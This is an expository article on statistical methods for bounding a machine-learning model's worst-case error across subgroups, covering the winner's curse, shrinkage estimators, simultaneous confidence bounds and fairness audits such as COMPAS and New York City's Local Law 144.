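# Lower confidence bounds on a model's worst-case error across unknown subgroups

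## Subgroups, error rates and confidence bounds

A model that makes few mistakes overall can still make many on some part of the population. A recidivism score may wrongly label one group of defendants "high-risk" far more often than another, and an image classifier may do well on common tumours and badly on a rare, aggressive kind. An auditor who suspects such a failure wants to know the error rate in the worst-served group. But labelled examples are limited, and dividing them among many groups makes each group's observed error rate noisy. A lower confidence bound on the worst-case error is a number computed from those examples that lies at or below the worst group's true error rate in at least, say, 95% of audits. If the bound exceeds the error rate the auditor can tolerate, the auditor can conclude, at that confidence level, that the model fails on some group. An upper confidence bound,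 which limits how high the worst group's error rate is likely to be, can support the claim that no group does badly.

### The model, the sample and the family of subgroups

The model stays fixed during the audit. The auditor does not need to see inside it, but does need an audit sample, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training and the model's predictions on them. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, call this sample an "audit trail" and assume that its examples are independent random draws from the population of interest.

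Generalizing from the sample to the population depends on that assumption. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Subgroup bounds also concern the wider population. An auditor interested only in the items at hand can count the mistakes and doesn't need a bound.

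The simplest way to score a prediction is the 0-1 loss: 1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right. The average loss over a set of examples is then the share that the model got wrong. A subgroup G is any part of the population with a membership rule, such as "women over 60". Its mass, P(G), is the share of the population that belongs to it, and its subgroup error is

e(G) = P(model wrong | member of G).

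Both numbers describe the population, so the auditor has to estimate them from the sample, using the number of members of G it contains and the share of those on which the model erred. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, define the same quantities for any loss between 0 and 1. The same definitions work for other error measures with little change. For example, if the auditor looks only at defendants who did not reoffend and counts each "high-risk" label as a mistake, e(G) becomes a false positive rate. Cherian and Candès audited the COMPAS recidivism algorithm in this way, using records of 6,781 people and 58 subpopulations formed from race, gender and age.

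The observed error in a subgroup is a point estimate, a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty. Its precision depends on how many members of the subgroup are in the sample, and the total sample size matters only because it affects that number. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population contributes about ten examples to a sample of 1,000, and an error rate computed from ten examples is very imprecise.

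The subgroup family is the set of subgroups about which the auditor makes a claim, and the worst-case error is the largest e(G) in that family. Families vary widely in size. The family in the COMPAS audit has 58 subgroups. Another of Cherian and Candès's examples has 1,275, which are all intervals of a single variable and often overlap. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), the family contains every subgroup whose share of the population meets some minimum.

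The auditor has to choose a restricted family of subgroups in advance, often with a minimum mass for each subgroup. Adding a subgroup to the family can raise the worst-case error but never lower it. A family of all possible subsets would include the set of all cases the model gets wrong, which has an error of 100%. Every imperfect model would therefore have the same worst-case error, and the measure couldn't distinguish between them.

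### Two ways a subgroup can be unknown

In the more common statistical problem, the auditor has defined the subgroups and knows which cases belong to each, but doesn't know which subgroup has the highest true error rate. For example, if age, sex and race are recorded for every case, the auditor can sort the cases into twenty or a thousand subgroups and compute an error rate for each, but every observed rate includes sampling error. Most of the theory of bounds on worst-case error addresses this problem. A bound can work here without identifying the worst subgroup. For instance, the test in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* determines whether some subgroup falls short, without needing to determine which one or by how much.

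The other problem is that subgroup membership may not be recorded. Tosh and Hsu use the term "hidden stratification" for meaningful divisions of the data that are unknown ahead of time. Their example is a lung-cancer classifier whose errors are concentrated on the less common, more aggressive cancers, in data that doesn't label cancer type. Missing subgroup information is common in medicine. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups.

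When recorded attributes don't capture the relevant subgroups, an algorithm can propose others. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, then sorted 22,281 test images into 15 clusters using image features and the model's own predictions. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across subgroups defined by recorded attributes. Accuracy was 0.61 in the worst cluster because the model called nearly every image positive, while about six in ten showed the condition. Because the model's predictions helped define the cluster, the finding is closer to showing that positive calls on images like these are often wrong than that the model serves a particular kind of patient badly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier paper by the same group (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), reports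 a cluster of 738 skin-lesion images on which a cancer classifier was right 5% of the time and which analysis by recorded attributes had not exposed.

A clustering rule fixed on separate data assigns every new case to a cluster, so the clusters form a specified family of subgroups like any other. But if no recorded feature predicts membership in a subgroup, the auditor cannot estimate that subgroup's error.

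### Why an average guarantee does not protect subgroups

The overall error rate is a weighted average. For any subgroup G,

overall error = P(G) × e(G) + (1 − P(G)) × (error among everyone else).

The last term cannot be negative, so e(G) is at most the overall error divided by P(G). The average alone gives no stronger bound. With an overall error of 5%, a subgroup that makes up 6% of the population could have an error of up to 83%, and the model could be wrong on every member of a subgroup that makes up 5% or less.

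A larger sample does not reveal a failing subgroup if the auditor looks only at the overall failure rate. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives an artificial example in which a system fails on 15% of tasks in a subgroup that makes up 1% of tasks, and on 2% of all others. The overall failure rate is 2.13%. An audit of 400 random cases, which passes the system if it can show that the overall rate is under 5%, passes it 85% of the time, although the subgroup's failure rate is three times that threshold. With 1,600 cases the system almost always passes, because the larger audit measures the overall rate more precisely and that rate is well under 5%.

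Intensive care offers an example with real data. Most alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, are false, and Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, built a system that silences some of them. It guarantees with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the silenced alarms are genuine. Alarms without a usable pulse signal, the trace from a blood-pressure line or a fingertip sensor, made up 6% of the evaluations. Among the silenced alarms in that group, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) among silenced alarms with all their signals present, so the risk in the small group was 2.6 times as high. The pooled rate was 3.1%, well below the 5% limit.

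The guarantee held, but the small group still exceeded the limit. The count of sixteen is small, and it includes some alarms more than once because the evaluation repeated the training with three random seeds on the same data. The direction was nevertheless the same for every seed, both at this budget and at a looser one of 10%. The public dataset does not identify hospitals, manufacturers or patients, so Syed and Yasaei could check only the division by presence or absence of signals. Manufacturers are therefore hidden strata, and it is not possible to tell from these data whether one manufacturer's monitors fare worse.

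The same thing happens with models that output a range of values instead of a single prediction. These models are judged by coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains the true value. Conformal prediction methods set the width of the ranges so that average coverage over the population reaches a target, such as 90%. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers in two groups of patients, with two forecasting models and two coverage targets. For each attribute, such as age, genetic risk or severity of dementia, they chose one subgroup before looking at coverage. If the attribute had a risk direction, they chose the subgroup at highest risk. Coverage in the chosen subgroup fell short of the target in 57 of 68 combinations, while average coverage stayed on target.

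The paper's abstract attributes all 57 shortfalls to ranges calibrated on the whole population, but its later analysis finds that such ranges fell short for only 44% of the high-risk subgroups. The higher figure seems to include failures of a second standard method, which calibrates on each subgroup separately and often had too few patients to do so. Even 44% is a high failure rate, and an average can hide it. A heart-disease screening study, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), gives a clearer example because it involves a single method. Coverage met the 90% target overall, but it was about 94% for women and 86% for men. By age, it was about 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those aged 60 and over, the group at highest risk.

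### What the 95% refers to

Suppose an auditor picks one subgroup before seeing any results, draws 50 of its members at random and finds the model wrong on 10, an observed error of 20%. A standard method gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 11%, because if the model's true error on the subgroup were below 11%, it would make 10 or more mistakes in 50 less than 5% of the time.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the general definition of a one-sided confidence bound for a chosen error probability α, such as 0.05. An upper bound is a number computed from the data that, with probability at least 1 − α, is greater than or equal to the true rate. A lower bound is less than or equal to the true rate, also with probability at least 1 − α.

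The probability in that definition is a property of the method. If the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, with the same model and 50 fresh members of the same subgroup each time, the true error would stay fixed, the bound would vary, and at least 95% of the bounds would be at or below the true error. But 95% is not the probability that the 11% bound from one particular audit is at or below the true error, because both of those values are fixed. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes a confidence procedure, which is random, from a confidence interval, which is one fixed result of it. Assigning a probability to the single result would require a prior distribution over possible error rates, which confidence bounds do not use.

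People often misinterpret confidence intervals, and experts do too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and professional statisticians. They found that respondents often read a confidence interval as a statement of where the true value probably lies.

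Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes a long run of valid applications, and that validity depends on how the analyst chose which results to present as well as on how the data arose. In the example above, the auditor picked the subgroup before seeing any results. If the auditor had looked through many subgroups and computed the bound only for the one with the most mistakes, the 11% bound would no longer have 95% confidence.

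An auditor who wants to examine a whole family therefore needs a stronger property, simultaneous validity. Write L(G) for the lower bound issued for subgroup G. The bounds are simultaneously valid at 95% if

P( L(G) ≤ e(G) for every G in the family ) ≥ 0.95.

The condition "for every G" is inside the probability, so the audit fails if any bound in the family is wrong. The auditor can therefore choose any bound after seeing them all. The largest L(G), for example, is a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, because it is at most the error of its own subgroup, which is at most the worst-case error. Cherian and Candès also aim for bounds that hold simultaneously, but their guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples.

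### An audit of twenty subgroups

A small hypothetical audit shows the difficulty. The auditor has 1,000 test items, 50 from each of 20 disjoint subgroups. Each subgroup makes up 5% of the population, and its 50 items are a random sample of its members. Because no item belongs to two subgroups, the 20 counts of mistakes are independent. Each mistake adds two percentage points to a subgroup's observed error.

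If the true error were 10% in every subgroup, the observed error in each would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so rates of 6% or 14% would not be unusual. The error rate over all 1,000 items would have a standard deviation of just under one point. If each of the 20 subgroups had a separate 95% bound that failed exactly 5% of the time, all 20 bounds would be correct in only about 36% of audits.

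The highest of the 20 observed error rates tends to overstate the worst-case error, because chance helps to decide which subgroup comes out highest. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

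## Why the highest observed subgroup error misleads

The winner's curse follows from a short argument. Write ê(G) for the error rate observed in subgroup G, and suppose that it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated audits equals the true rate e(G). Let W be the subgroup with the highest true error. In any single audit the highest observed rate is at least as large as the rate observed in W, because W is one of the candidates. The same must then hold for the averages:

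E[ max ê(G) ] ≥ E[ ê(W) ] = e(W) = max e(G).

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) get the same result in *Valuing Winners* for the best-performing treatment in a randomized experiment. They use Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function.

The bias is the average amount by which the highest observed rate exceeds W's observed rate. This amount is zero when W has the highest observed rate. The bias is therefore large when other subgroups often have higher observed rates than W, as they do when the true rates are nearly tied, and when their observed rates are much higher than W's, as they can be when each subgroup has few labelled examples. The following averages, calculated from the binomial distribution, are for variations on the audit of twenty subgroups.

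| Subgroups | Items in each | True error rates | Worst-case error | Average highest observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | all 10% | 10% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 50 | all 10% | 10% | 21.9% |
| 20 | 500 | all 10% | 10% | 12.6% |
| 20 | 50 | one 30%, the rest 10% | 30% | 30.1% |

In the last row the bias almost vanishes, because one subgroup is so much worse than the rest that it nearly always has the highest observed rate. That rate still can't serve as a 95% lower confidence bound, because it exceeds the true rate of 30% in about 43% of audits, and a 95% bound may do so in at most 5%.

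Berman and colleagues distinguish two easily confused versions of the winner's curse. One is the gap between the highest observed rate and the true worst-case error, and the other is the gap between that observed rate and the true error of the subgroup that produced it. The second gap is at least as large, because that subgroup may not be the worst one. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate did best when the true differences were large, while cross-fitting, which selects the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, did best when they were small. An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which situation applies.

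### The calculation for twenty subgroups

Return to the audit with 50 items in each of 20 disjoint subgroups, and suppose that the model's true error is exactly 10% in all of them. The number of mistakes in one subgroup then follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and probability 0.1. An observed rate of 18% or more means at least nine mistakes, and the chance of that in one subgroup is

P(9 or more) = 1 − Σ C(50, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50−k), summed over k = 0 to 8,

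which is about 0.058. The counts are independent, so the chance that all 20 subgroups stay below nine mistakes is (1 − 0.058)^20, or about 0.30. In the other 70% of audits, at least one subgroup shows an error of 18% or more.

Suppose the auditor tolerates an error rate of up to 15% and fails the model if any subgroup's observed rate is higher. Eight mistakes in a subgroup (16%) are enough to fail it, and at least one of the 20 subgroups reaches eight in about 93% of audits. The auditor would therefore nearly always fail a model whose true error rate is within the limit in every subgroup.

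Computing a separate lower confidence bound for each subgroup helps, but not enough. The exact binomial lower bound at 95% confidence lies above 10% only if a count as high as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time at a true error of 10%. Nine mistakes are too common for that, at 5.8%. Ten or more occur with probability 0.0245, so the bound exceeds the truth when a subgroup shows at least ten mistakes. Across 20 subgroups,

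P(at least one bound exceeds 10%) = 1 − (1 − 0.0245)^20 ≈ 0.39.

An auditor who reported the largest of these 20 bounds as a 95% lower bound on the worst-case error would be wrong in 39% of audits. The rate would be 64% if each bound failed exactly 5% of the time, but mistakes come in whole numbers, so the exact bound fails somewhat less often than that at this sample size.

### Averaging over a bad pocket

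An auditor can reduce the noise by merging small subgroups into broad ones, but a broad subgroup's average can hide a failure just as the overall average can. Suppose the model errs on 50% of cases in a pocket that makes up a tenth of a broad subgroup, and on 5.6% of the rest. The broad subgroup's error is then 10%. If the family contains the broad subgroup but not the pocket, even a perfect estimate of the family's worst-case error will not reveal the pocket's 50% error rate.

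Hiring data show this on a large scale. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by algorithms from the vendor pymetrics. They measured selection rates instead of errors and compared groups by the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Over all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. A second aggregate in the paper, which includes only positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race, gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84, so both figures are above the threshold.

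The results were different when positions were examined individually. Of 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explains the mechanism using a hypothetical model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced.

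But checking hundreds of positions brings back the winner's curse, since some will look bad by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among flagged positions. The share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. For Hispanic applicants it fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so most of their apparent failures may have been noise. The correction is weaker than simultaneous validity because it allows some false alarms among the flagged positions. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so we can't tell from the data whether the same pattern holds among them.

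*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found a similar contrast for gender. Women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shortlisting ratio for mid-salary jobs was 0.786, and salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

### The case for better point estimates

Narrow subgroups give noisy estimates and broad ones can hide failures, but an auditor can keep the narrow subgroups and estimate their error rates more cleverly. Subgroups served by the same model often have similar error rates, so results from the others carry information about a subgroup with only a few examples. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. The simplest version pulls each observed rate towards the overall mean m:

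estimate = m + w × (observed rate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here σ²/n is the sampling variance of a rate computed from n examples, and τ² is the variance of the true rates across subgroups. As n grows, w rises from near 0 to near 1, and the estimate moves from the mean toward the observed rate. Suppose the mean is 10%, true rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and σ² is 0.09, the value for an error rate of 10%. A subgroup with 50 examples then has a weight of one third, so an observed error of 20% becomes an estimate of 13.3%. With 500 examples, the same observed error would give an estimate of 18.3%.

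This shrinkage counteracts the winner's curse. If all 20 subgroups have the same true error, the observed rates vary about as much as expected from sampling noise alone. An estimate of τ² from the data will then usually be close to zero, so the method will pull the extreme rates most of the way back to 10%.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a more detailed version for subgroups formed from several attributes. It models each subgroup's true error as the sum of a component common to everyone, components for attributes such as sex and age, and a component specific to the combination. Each component has its own variance. If error varies a lot with age but little with sex, the estimate for older women draws mainly on data from other older people. SureMap sets the variances by minimizing Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which uses the same data to estimate the squared error of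 the resulting estimates, so no data has to be held out. A version for several organizations that use the same model also combines information across organizations, and needs only their subgroup averages and counts and an estimate of the variance.

Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with the rates in the full data. On hospital records of diabetes patients and on census records, it was significantly more accurate than every alternative they tested, and accuracy improved most for small subgroups. On speech recognition, it roughly matched an older shrinkage method. They also evaluated an income classifier across 50 US states and territories, sampling a tenth of the data. Using data from other places to inform each estimate typically halved the estimates' average error compared with the observed rates, but made the estimates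 worse in two of the 50. In a speech recognition test, the estimates' error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in each of 20 sets of recordings.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reach a similar result by regression. Their method predicts each subgroup's observed rate from its attributes, an indicator for the subgroup itself, and background variables such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. It gives more weight to subgroups with more data. A lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each coefficient, sets many coefficients to zero. With no penalty the method returns the observed rates, and with a very large one it gives every subgroup the same rate. They choose a penalty in between by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression on part of the data and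 tests it on the rest.

Herlihy and colleagues' diabetes example shows why methods such as structured regression are attractive. Their evaluation sample of 5,000 included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 subgroups formed from race, age and sex had fewer than 25 members. Structured regression was much more accurate than the observed rates, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer, though two simpler shrinkage methods performed about as well overall. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and, averaged over all subgroups, contained the true rate about as often as they should.

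For an auditor who needs one best guess for each of many small subgroups, this is strong evidence for using shrinkage instead of the raw rates.

### Why a lower average error is not a guarantee

These studies measure accuracy as an average over subgroups, and an estimator can have a low average error while being far off for the worst subgroup. Suppose 19 of the 20 subgroups have a true error of 10% and the last has 25%. An auditor could assign the overall observed rate, about 10.75%, to all of them. The average absolute error of these estimates would be about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.4 for the separately observed rates, but they would understate the worst subgroup's error by about 14 points.

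With the weight of one third from the earlier example, a subgroup with a true error of 25% would receive an estimate of 15% on average. SureMap and structured regression would normally shrink less than this, because they choose the amount from the data, but they err in the same direction. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is, and recommend examining confidence intervals as well. In Herlihy and colleagues' analysis of speech recognition, structured regression pulled the highest error rates, those for Black men, towards the mean.

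Confidence intervals don't solve the problem if their coverage also holds only on average. Twenty intervals have an average coverage of 95% if nineteen always contain the true rate and the twentieth never does. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, point out that intervals based on shrinkage can have much lower coverage for a group whose mean is far from the others, which is the kind of group an auditor is looking for. In their example, a study uses test scores to identify an underperforming school. A county superintendent may care only how often such intervals are right across all the schools the study might pick, while the staff of one school care how often they are right when the study picks theirs.

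A bound on the worst-case error must be correct with a stated probability, whichever subgroup is worst and however much it differs from the rest. Shrinkage improves accuracy by assuming that subgroups are somewhat similar, but a small, unusual subgroup may have too little data to show that this assumption is wrong. Corrected bounds for a selected subgroup account for the selection directly.

### Bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144

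New York City requires point estimates of this kind by law. Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that an audit must include at least selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The department "has not set a specific requirement for statistical significance", and neither the FAQ nor the implementing rule requires confidence bounds.

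DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a worked example with 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Only one group, Native American or Alaska Native women, has an impact ratio below 0.8, and it is also the smallest. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in it, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An exact 95% confidence interval for the group's selection rate runs from about 18% to 67%, so the data are compatible with both a severe disadvantage and none.

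The winner's curse also affects the impact ratio's denominator, which is the highest rate observed in any category. In the rule's second example, which uses scores, the highest rate is 75%, observed in one group of 16 people and another of four. If chance inflated that rate, it lowered the ratio of every other category.

The rule lets the auditor omit the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the reason for the omission, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. The 17 women in the first example are about 0.7% of the data, so an auditor could either leave out their ratio or publish it with no measure of uncertainty.

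The law's minimum requirements also permit averaging that can hide poor results in a subgroup. Several employers can pool their data for one audit, and the FAQ does not require that they used the tool to fill the same type of position. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study of 391 employers covered by the law, only 5% of which had posted an audit report. Impact ratios were above 0.80 in 96% of the posted audits. Fair tools could explain that result, but so could pooling across positions or employers' reluctance to post unfavorable audits.

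## What a lower bound proves and what an upper bound proves

The New York audits publish observed ratios with no bound on either side. An auditor who wants to add one has to choose between a lower and an upper bound. If the auditor tolerates a worst-case error of 15%, a lower bound of 22% shows that the model fails the audit, because its error rate on some subgroup is at least 22%. But a lower bound can never show that a model passes. Zero is a valid lower bound on any error rate, even with no data. A lower bound near zero may come from a good model or from a small sample.

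An auditor needs an upper bound on error to clear a model. A bound showing with 95% confidence that no subgroup's error exceeds 12% is a certificate of adequacy for any limit of 12% or more. deVadoss applies this rule to AI deployments, certifying one only if an exact upper bound on its failure rate is at or below the threshold.

Accuracy is one minus error, so an upper bound of 12% on error is the same as a lower bound of 88% on accuracy. Some papers use "lower bound" in this sense. For example, Cherian and Candès put a lower bound of 80.2% on the coverage of prediction ranges, which limits how bad the model can be.

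### The largest lower bound

When the lower bounds L(G) are simultaneously valid at 95%, all of them are correct together in at least 95% of audits. In any such audit, let H be the subgroup with the largest lower bound. Then

max L(G) = L(H) ≤ e(H) ≤ max e(G).

The largest lower bound, L(H), is therefore valid for the worst-case error, even though the data determine which subgroup H is. If L(H) exceeds the threshold, the auditor can also name H as a failing subgroup, though another subgroup may have a higher error.

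If the bounds are valid individually but not jointly, L(H) ≤ e(H) can fail, and one false bound is enough to invalidate the result. The 39% failure rate for twenty subgroups with a true error of 10% would rise to about 92% for 100 such subgroups.

This argument needs slightly less than simultaneous validity. If a subgroup's true error is 5%, a lower bound of 8% is false, but it doesn't invalidate the largest lower bound as a bound on the worst-case error if another subgroup's true error is 30%. But the auditor can't assume that one subgroup has a much higher error than the rest, and when all the true rates are equal, any false bound makes the largest bound false too.

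An auditor can avoid the correction by choosing one subgroup before seeing its results. That subgroup's error is at most the worst-case error, so an ordinary 95% lower bound on it is also a 95% lower bound on the worst case. If the auditor chose badly, the bound is still valid but may be too low to be useful. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which audits the labels of a ten-class image dataset, puts lower and upper bounds on the average risk of the three riskiest classes. The lower bound uses only the three classes with the highest predicted risk. The upper bound uses all 120 possible sets of three, since any of them could be the riskiest.

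### The largest upper bound

Now suppose the auditor computes an ordinary 95% upper bound U(G) for each subgroup, with no correction for their number. Let W be the subgroup with the highest true error, or any one of them if there is a tie. The auditor doesn't know which subgroup W is, but the model, the population and the family determine it before any sampling takes place. Then

max U(G) ≥ U(W) ≥ e(W) = max e(G).

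The largest upper bound is always at least U(W), and U(W) is at least the error on the worst subgroup W with probability at least 95%, because it is an ordinary upper bound on one fixed subgroup. The largest upper bound is therefore a valid 95% upper bound on the worst-case error, however many subgroups the family has and even if they overlap. Some of the other upper bounds may be too low, but that can't make the maximum smaller than U(W).

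Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger. The null hypothesis is that at least one subgroup exceeds the limit, and the auditor rejects it only after rejecting, for every subgroup, the hypothesis that the subgroup exceeds the limit. The search for a failure is a union-intersection test. Its null hypothesis is that every subgroup is within the limit, and the auditor rejects it after finding enough evidence that any one subgroup exceeds the limit.

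*Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (de Heide, 2026) examines a similar puzzle in identifying the best of several options. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability among several tests, and de Heide points out that it needs to count only the hypotheses that can be true at the same time. If a model is adequate, "this subgroup is within the limit" is true of all twenty subgroups, so the auditor has twenty separate chances to make a false accusation. A false clearance, by contrast, can happen only if the upper bound on W is too low, which is a single event.

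*Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (Li, Fan and Yang, 2026) applies the mirror image of this proof to clinical trials. A trial's result can depend on how the analysts rank outcomes such as hospitalization and quality of life, so the paper bounds the smallest benefit over all the rankings that the trial's plan allows. It computes the usual lower limit for each ranking and reports the smallest, without correcting for the number of rankings. The simulations used six analyses and a permitted error rate of 2.5%. When one analysis was slightly unfavourable and the rest were favourable, the method wrongly declared a benefit in 2.5% and 2.3% of trials at two sample sizes. When the treatment had no effect in any of the six, the rates were 0.8% and 0.6%. The method is therefore most conservative when the benefit is nearly the same in every analysis.

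### What the upper bound costs

That caution makes it hard to clear a good model. With 50 items in a subgroup, the exact upper bound is at or below 15% only if the model makes three mistakes or fewer. The auditor can clear the model at that limit only if all twenty subgroups meet this condition. A model with a true error of 5% in every subgroup would pass only about 0.4% of audits, and one with 2% would pass about 70%.

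*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives the general rule for claims that require every test to succeed: the analyst needs to adjust the false-negative rate of each test, but not the false-positive rate. In *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) calculate the sample size needed for an AI audit of this form. A vendor claims that a classifier can meet an error limit under at least one of many permitted rules for declining to answer hard cases. To refute the claim, the auditor has to show that every rule fails. The false-positive rate of each test needs no correction, because a true claim has one fixed rule that makes it true. But a rule may combine up to K separate ranges of the classifier's score, and the sample size needed grows roughly in proportion to K. A larger K allows more rules, so one is more likely to look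 good by chance, which is the winner's curse again.

Missing data are a more basic obstacle. If the sample contains no members of some subgroup, the upper bound for that subgroup is 100%, and so is the upper bound on the worst-case error. Even if the sample contains ten members and the model makes no mistakes on them, the subgroup's upper bound is still 26%. The auditor can collect more labels for such a subgroup, or leave it out of the family before the audit and make a narrower claim.

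Even an auditor who can direct the sampling pays more to clear a model than to convict it. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, derive minimum average sample sizes for deciding whether the lowest of several means is below a threshold, and the same argument works for the highest. Write t for the threshold and d(e, t) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data distinguish an error rate e from t. The minimum is proportional to

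1 / d(e(W), t) if the worst subgroup exceeds the threshold, and

Σ 1 / d(e(G), t), summed over all subgroups, if none does.

With a threshold of 15% and a 5% chance of a wrong decision, an auditor needs at least about 290 samples on average to prove that a model fails when its worst subgroup has an error of 20%. Proving that a model passes when it has twenty subgroups, each with an error of 10%, takes at least about 4,900 on average. The first figure assumes that the auditor samples only the worst subgroup. An auditor who doesn't know which subgroup is worst has to sample others too.

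### Clearing some subgroups and not others

The second proof supports only the claim that the whole family is within the limit. Auditors often want to report which subgroups passed and which didn't, and to do that they need to correct for multiple comparisons. Suppose all twenty subgroups have a true error just above 15%, and the auditor certifies each one whose upper bound is at or below 15%. Each subgroup has a 4.6% chance of passing by luck, with three mistakes or fewer, so at least one is falsely certified in about 61% of audits. The chance that all twenty pass, and the auditor wrongly clears the whole family, is practically zero.

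The proof fails here because the subgroups in the claim depend on the data, so no fixed W exists. The same difficulty arises in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), which bounds the largest probability among categories that never appeared in a sample. If a category fixed in advance never appears in n draws, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 draws. For the most probable unseen category, the simplest valid bound is log(M/0.05)/n, where M is the total number of categories. With 100 categories and 1,000 draws, that is about 0.76%.

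An auditor who wants to certify chosen subgroups therefore needs upper bounds that are simultaneously valid.

### Why failing to find a failure does not clear a model

An audit that finds no significant disparity does not prove that there is none. Suppose an auditor samples 50 members of one subgroup, chosen in advance, and the limit on its error rate is 15%. Thirteen or more mistakes put the 95% lower bound above the limit and prove a failure. Three or fewer put the upper bound at or below the limit and prove adequacy. Four to twelve mistakes prove neither. If the subgroup's true error rate is 20%, the count falls in this range about 81% of the time, so an auditor who treated "no failure found" as a pass would usually approve the model even though it exceeds the limit.

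Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, criticize research and regulatory practice for relying on tests of this kind. They propose three verdicts: pass if the whole confidence interval is inside the tolerated range, fail if it is entirely outside, and "insufficient information" otherwise. "Insufficient information" is not a pass and should lead to more data collection. For a single subgroup, the chance of a wrong verdict is still at most 5% when both 95% bounds are used this way, because only a fail can be wrong if the subgroup's true error is within the limit, and only a pass if it is above.

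Huang and Hooker also show how a badly calibrated test can find nothing. They examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for signs that a pricing variable was standing in for race. The standard formula overstated the sampling error and flagged no insurer, while their corrected formula flagged 16 on the same data. They treat the result as an illustration because the data describe zip codes, not individual customers.

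A bound can give positive evidence for a claim that previously rested on a lack of evidence against it. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the algorithm by citing the share of "high-risk" defendants who did reoffend, and reported no significant racial bias by that measure. Cherian and Candès computed a lower bound on the racial difference in this share. With 90% confidence, the share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants, so at that confidence level a "high-risk" label was not less reliable for African-American defendants overall. When they divided the defendants further by age and sex, their simultaneous intervals supported Northpointe's claim for several African-American subgroups but not for all.

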